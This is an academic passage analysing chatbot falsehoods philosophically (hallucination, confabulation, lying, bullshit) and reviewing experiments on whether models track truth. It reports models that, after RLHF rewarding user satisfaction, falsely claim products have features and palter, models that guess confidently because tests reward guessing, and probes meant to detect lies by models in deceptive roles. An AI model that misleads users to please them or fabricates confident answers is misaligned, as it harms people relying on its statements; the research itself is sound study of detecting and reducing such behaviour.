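A language model can invent references even if it predicts text as well as anyone could. Suppose it has to produce an author's surname and considers 25 surnames equally likely. These estimates may be exactly right for the texts in which such references appear, but the chatbot has to print one name, and whichever it picks has only a 4% chance of being correct. If it is just as unsure about the second author and the year, the chance of getting all three right is one in 15,625. The result looks like a real reference but almost certainly isn't one, even though nothing has gone wrong with the predictions. If researchers constantly cited one real paper on the topic and the model gave that paper a low probability,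 that would be a failure to predict text.

DeVilling argues that raters prefer confident, complete answers and mark models down for admitting ignorance, so a model asked for a citation learns to invent authors and journals. If the raters don't check references, an invented citation earns approval and the model has performed its function. It may even have represented the raters' tastes correctly. A model trained this way is closer to Frankfurt's bluffing student than one trained to predict text, because its training rewarded seeming knowledgeable. But DeVilling goes too far in saying that truth makes no difference to this training, since some raters may look up the reference and reject it.

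If the designers meant the chatbot to answer truthfully, the invented reference is a misrepresentation in the same way as a false reading on a fuel gauge. It is harder to say why the model failed. If it had no information about octopus research and no way to search for any, it resembles the coffee machine without coffee, although that machine doesn't normally produce something that looks like coffee. If the designers also meant the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know, the missing information doesn't excuse the invented paper. The fault is then in the chatbot. Either something has damaged a working model, or the design never enabled it to detect when it lacks information, in which case it is like a failed prototype of a can opener that didn't work even when new.

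An internal state may carry information that the model itself uses. Suppose the chatbot is compiling a bibliography without help. When an internal state K is active, the model treats a paper as real and summarises it. When K is inactive, the model searches a catalogue first. Training strengthened this arrangement because it reduced errors. If K is active for the octopus paper, which doesn't exist, the model skips the search and summarises it anyway. K has then misrepresented the paper as real, and the model has made something like an honest mistake.

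Now suppose that K is inactive, as it should be, but the chatbot prints the reference anyway. K hasn't misrepresented anything, and only the answer is false. If K generally has no effect on the model's answers, this looks like bullshit. If the model prints the reference to make the student believe something that K marks as doubtful, it is closer to a lie. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate honest mistakes from bullshit by making a similar comparison between what a model claims and the probability it internally assigns to the claim.

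A model can have several of these functions at once. For example, its designers may intend it to answer truthfully while its training rewards answers that please raters. In that case, the octopus reference is a misrepresentation by the designers' standard and also bullshit in DeVilling's sense.

### Hallucination and confabulation

In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), Pantsar and Fabry named hallucination, confabulation and bullshit as the most common metaphors from human psychology for a chatbot's false statements.

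A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that language models don't perceive anything, so they can't misperceive. The octopus reference supports them, since the chatbot wasn't looking at anything when it produced it. But many current models also process images. If the student uploaded a photograph of a bibliography and the model reported an entry that wasn't in it, "hallucination" would be a better description.

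Hicks, Humphries and Slater also object that a hallucination is a departure from the normal process, whereas a model produces its true and false statements in the same way. This is a good reason not to assume that something has broken down, but it doesn't rule out a failure, because a fuel gauge with its float jammed halfway up also gives its true and false readings in the same way.

OpenAI uses "hallucination" without any reference to perception. In a 2025 passage that Wyatt quotes, Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". By this definition, the octopus reference is a hallucination under all four functions, and so is a confident lie. The term therefore identifies a type of output without explaining it. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to training and testing that reward guessing more than admitting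 uncertainty. On this account, hallucination is a learned habit, like the behaviour DeVilling calls bullshit, rather than a breakdown.

"Confabulation" is more specific. People who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with false information, without intending to deceive anyone. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes Gilboa and Moscovitch, who call this "honest lying". The writer Benj Edwards prefers the word for chatbots because they also fill gaps creatively. The word fits the octopus reference better than "hallucination" because the model produced the kind of detail a real memory would have supplied.

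Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject this word too. They say it suggests that the model generally tries to convey accurate information and makes things up only when it has a gap. The criticism is fair if the model's function is to predict text or please raters. But the suggestion is roughly right if the model's function is to answer truthfully, and it gives correct references for well-known papers but invents them for obscure ones.

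"Confabulation" fits best when K wrongly marks the paper as real, because the model then has something like a false memory. The word is misleading when K is inactive and the chatbot prints the reference anyway. People who confabulate don't realise that what they say is false, whereas this model has a state that marks the paper as doubtful and could have prompted a search.

### Which diagnoses need content of the system's own

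A coffee machine can malfunction by breaking down, or fail in unfavourable conditions because it has run out of coffee, without representing anything. Both kinds of failure therefore require only a function, and an assigned function is enough.

Misrepresentation requires content, but that content can come from outside the model. The octopus reference can be false because English words have their usual meanings, and it can count as a failure because the designers wanted true answers. Even K's mistake may be a mistake only by the designers' standard, if K's function derives from their intentions. If the model's outputs are meaningless, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, the printed reference isn't false, though it still fails to help the student and K may still misrepresent.

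To lie, a chatbot would need a belief and an intention to deceive that were its own. Suppose a shop programs its website to display "only one left" whenever the stock count is above 40. The program contains a correct count and displays a false statement, but only the shop is lying, because the count isn't the program's own belief. An honest mistake also requires a belief, so "confabulation", taken literally, requires one too.

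Definitions of bullshit differ on whether the system must have content of its own. DeVilling's requires only that training reward convincing assertions, and the meaning of those assertions can be borrowed. Frankfurt's requires a speaker who intends to hide indifference to the truth, and a chatbot whose only purposes came from other people would have no such intention of its own. Frankfurt's definition might still fit the company behind the chatbot, if the company advertised the chatbot's references as reliable without caring whether they were real.

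## Experiments on whether language models track truth

The internal state K in the octopus example was imaginary, but researchers have looked for something like it in real models. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues tested whether models' claims to users depended on what those models rated as likely.

Such experiments can show that a model carries information about what is true, and some can also show that it uses this information when it answers. It is harder to show that training selected a state because it carried this information, but the state can get a function from training only if that happened.

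### Claims and internal estimates

Liang and colleagues measured a model's internal estimate by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to the answer "true". They then correlated these probabilities with the model's claims to users. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation.

Suppose three shop chatbots describe the same four televisions, and all three make the same estimates of whether each one can play 3D films:

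| Estimated chance that it plays 3D films | Sincere chatbot | Lying chatbot | Bluffing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |
| 80% | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| 20% | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |
| 10% | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Correlation | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The sincere chatbot and the liar both score near 0, because both make claims that depend on their estimates. Only the sign of the correlation distinguishes them. The index is undefined for a chatbot that always says yes, because a correlation can't be calculated when the answers don't vary.

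In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper sees only the prices, while the chatbot also has a list of features with some entries missing. Liang and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted in one version and lacked it in another, and in the third the list didn't specify. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

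| What the chatbot's list said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one scenario, a shopper wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, Llama-2-7b answered that the list didn't give the screen type for two of the three televisions. After RLHF, it suggested that those two might offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

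RLHF raised the Bullshit Index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues think that the models' claims had come to depend less on their estimates about the products, and that the estimates themselves had not become much worse.

This experiment also comes closer than most to showing selection, because it compares the same models before and after training with a known reward. The share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, and false claims also increased. That is good evidence that this training selected for pleasing users, and it fits DeVilling's definition of bullshit. The experiment doesn't show what happens when training rewards accuracy instead. The "internal" estimate is also the model's answer to a different question, so it may not reflect any single state like K.

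Liang and colleagues also wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 types of AI assistant, such as a car salesperson with a red car whose engine misfires. A user might ask for a general description or say they assumed the problem wasn't serious. Another language model then checked the replies for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step before replying, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Its Bullshit Index didn't change significantly, but it was already 0.952 and had little room to rise. These categories are hard to apply. People who judged some of the replies agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

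### Why guessing can pay

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, argues that testing rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a model with one chance in 15,625 of getting the octopus reference right still has a higher expected score if it guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors.

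One proposal is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, its expected score for answering is *c* − 3(1 − *c*), or 4*c* − 3. This is above zero only if *c* is more than 75%.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
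|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

A test that rewards answering only above a confidence level *t* must penalize wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining produces false answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true.

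These are arguments about what a scoring rule or training objective favours, not observations of a state that training strengthened. Developers use test scores to choose among data, methods and models. If they keep the models that guess, they may have selected for guessing, roughly as breeders selected for long tails in pigeons. Confirming this would require records of what the developers tried and rejected.

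### How often models answer falsely

For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the same team tested four leading models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short but difficult factual questions. The percentages of wrong and declined answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
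| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

When the question stated a penalty for errors, the models declined more often as the penalty rose, which suggests that they used some information about their own reliability. But with a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

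The models also had information they didn't use when they answered only once. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. Its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%, but that would still lower its score on a test that counts only right answers.

Two smaller OpenAI models differed even more. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could decline. GPT-5-mini therefore carries information about which of its answers are likely to be right, and uses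 it to decide whether to answer. OpenAI may have trained it to do this, but the test can't show what the training rewarded.

The website Live in the Future gives second-hand figures for three models from the spring of 2026 on another test, AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one, was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't describe the latest systems.

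### Known and unknown names

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn what makes it decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a tool that breaks a network's activity into many simpler patterns, called features. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones.

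They then changed the features to see whether the answers changed. The chat version of the model normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up facts about him when the researchers boosted the known-name feature. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's influence from the network made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features therefore carry information about which names the model recognizes, and this information affects whether the model answers.

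There is also some evidence of selection. Ferrando and colleagues found the features using tools trained on the model before it was fine-tuned for chat, yet the same features affected the chat model's refusals. Similarly, state C in Dretske's rat already occurred when the light was on before learning connected C with pressing the bar. Google has reported that Gemma's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. If fine-tuning connected the unknown-name feature with refusals because the feature marked names the model knew little about, the feature now has the function of marking them. But the researchers did not observe this connection forming, so the evidence is indirect.

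These features are the nearest real counterpart to K, but knowing a name is different from giving a true answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 questions with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near that city's. It may also give a wrong birthplace for someone it has learned almost nothing about. To separate these errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. A large change in the model's predictions showed that it had been relying on something it had learned about that name.

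Existing methods of detecting errors from Llama's internal states scored 0.86 to 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on errors about unfamiliar subjects, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of the "Chicago" type. The researchers could train a model to decline 82% of the questions that led to the first kind of error, but only 33% of those that led to the second. They conclude that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

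This makes it harder to classify the "Chicago" answer. The relevant state misrepresents this answer if its function is to mark true answers, but it is correct if its function is to mark familiar names, because Obama is familiar. Stich's puzzle about the rat's state arises again, since familiar names and true answers usually go together. Cheang and colleagues tested cases where the two differ, but that doesn't settle which of them training selected for.

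### Questions that can't be answered

A model can also answer a question despite carrying a signal that it should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference correctly predicted 97.6% of the time whether the model would answer or decline.

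This difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, averaging 0.81 on the same scale from chance to perfect. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice to answer or decline to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push towards declining tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Strengthening the later group affects the choice. Multiplying its output by up to three cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also made the models decline more questions that they could have answered (41.5%, up from 32.0%).

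A small classifier that read the components' activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leanings did. The models therefore carry more information about answerability than they use. This partly resembles the case in which K is inactive but the chatbot prints the reference anyway, except that here the signal affects the models' answers and other parts of the network outweigh it. The failure is therefore neither an honest mistake nor complete indifference to the truth. The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. It also compares finished models, so it can't show whether training strengthened the later components because they marked unanswerable questions.

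### Probes for truth

Other researchers have looked for a more general signal of truth. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activity as input, to separate true statements from false ones. If the probe succeeds, the network's activity contains information that distinguishes them. But the network may not use that information, and the information may be about something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

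*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports a test of whether models use the directions that probes find. The researchers trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then shifted the activity of Llama 2 models along each probe's direction as the models processed statements about translations from Spanish, a topic the probes hadn't encountered. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, one type of probe scored 0.85 with the 13-billion-parameter model. Another type, trained on the same city statements, scored only 0.33. Probes trained on the same statements can therefore find directions that differ greatly in how much they affect the model's answers.

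The experiment also included a probe trained only to distinguish likely from unlikely text. Its direction scored 0.70 in the same test, so much of the apparent effect of truth might be an effect of likelihood. The two effects were easier to separate in the 70-billion-parameter model, at least when the researchers tried to make true statements seem false. In that case, the truth probe scored 0.95 and the likelihood probe 0.27.

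In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found further evidence that models use such directions. When they moved a model's representation of a premise along one, its representation of the conclusion moved too, so the direction seems to play a part in how models draw inferences. But surrounding sentences that had no bearing on a statement's truth also changed the probes' outputs.

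Negated statements can reveal when a probe has learned something other than truth. A probe might learn only that "Paris" and "France" go together, and would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in layers 4 to 10 of a network, where probes trained on plain statements classified those statements almost perfectly but got almost all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, such probes classified both kinds well.

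Probes trained on one type of task also tend to do badly on others, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found in three open models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that a model may have some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only in one, which could explain both the failures and the successes. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), consistent directions appear only in more capable models, though its experiments didn't test whether the models use them.

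*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of the objection about correlation. It uses 8,916 answers from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered both as an ordinary assistant and in a role that denies established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes tested failed to detect the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play the role.

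To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers built three further tests in which truth no longer went with something it usually accompanies:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier questions in the conversation had wrong answers, and a scoring rule rewarded them, so the model became more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The model played someone who privately held a false belief, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, but had no instruction to express it.
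- **Obedience.** The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions, and this probe passed all three tests. This is good evidence that the models carry information about truth that isn't just likelihood, obedience or the beliefs of a character they are playing. But the new probe only reads the models' activity, so it can't show whether they use this information when they answer, or why training produced the signal.
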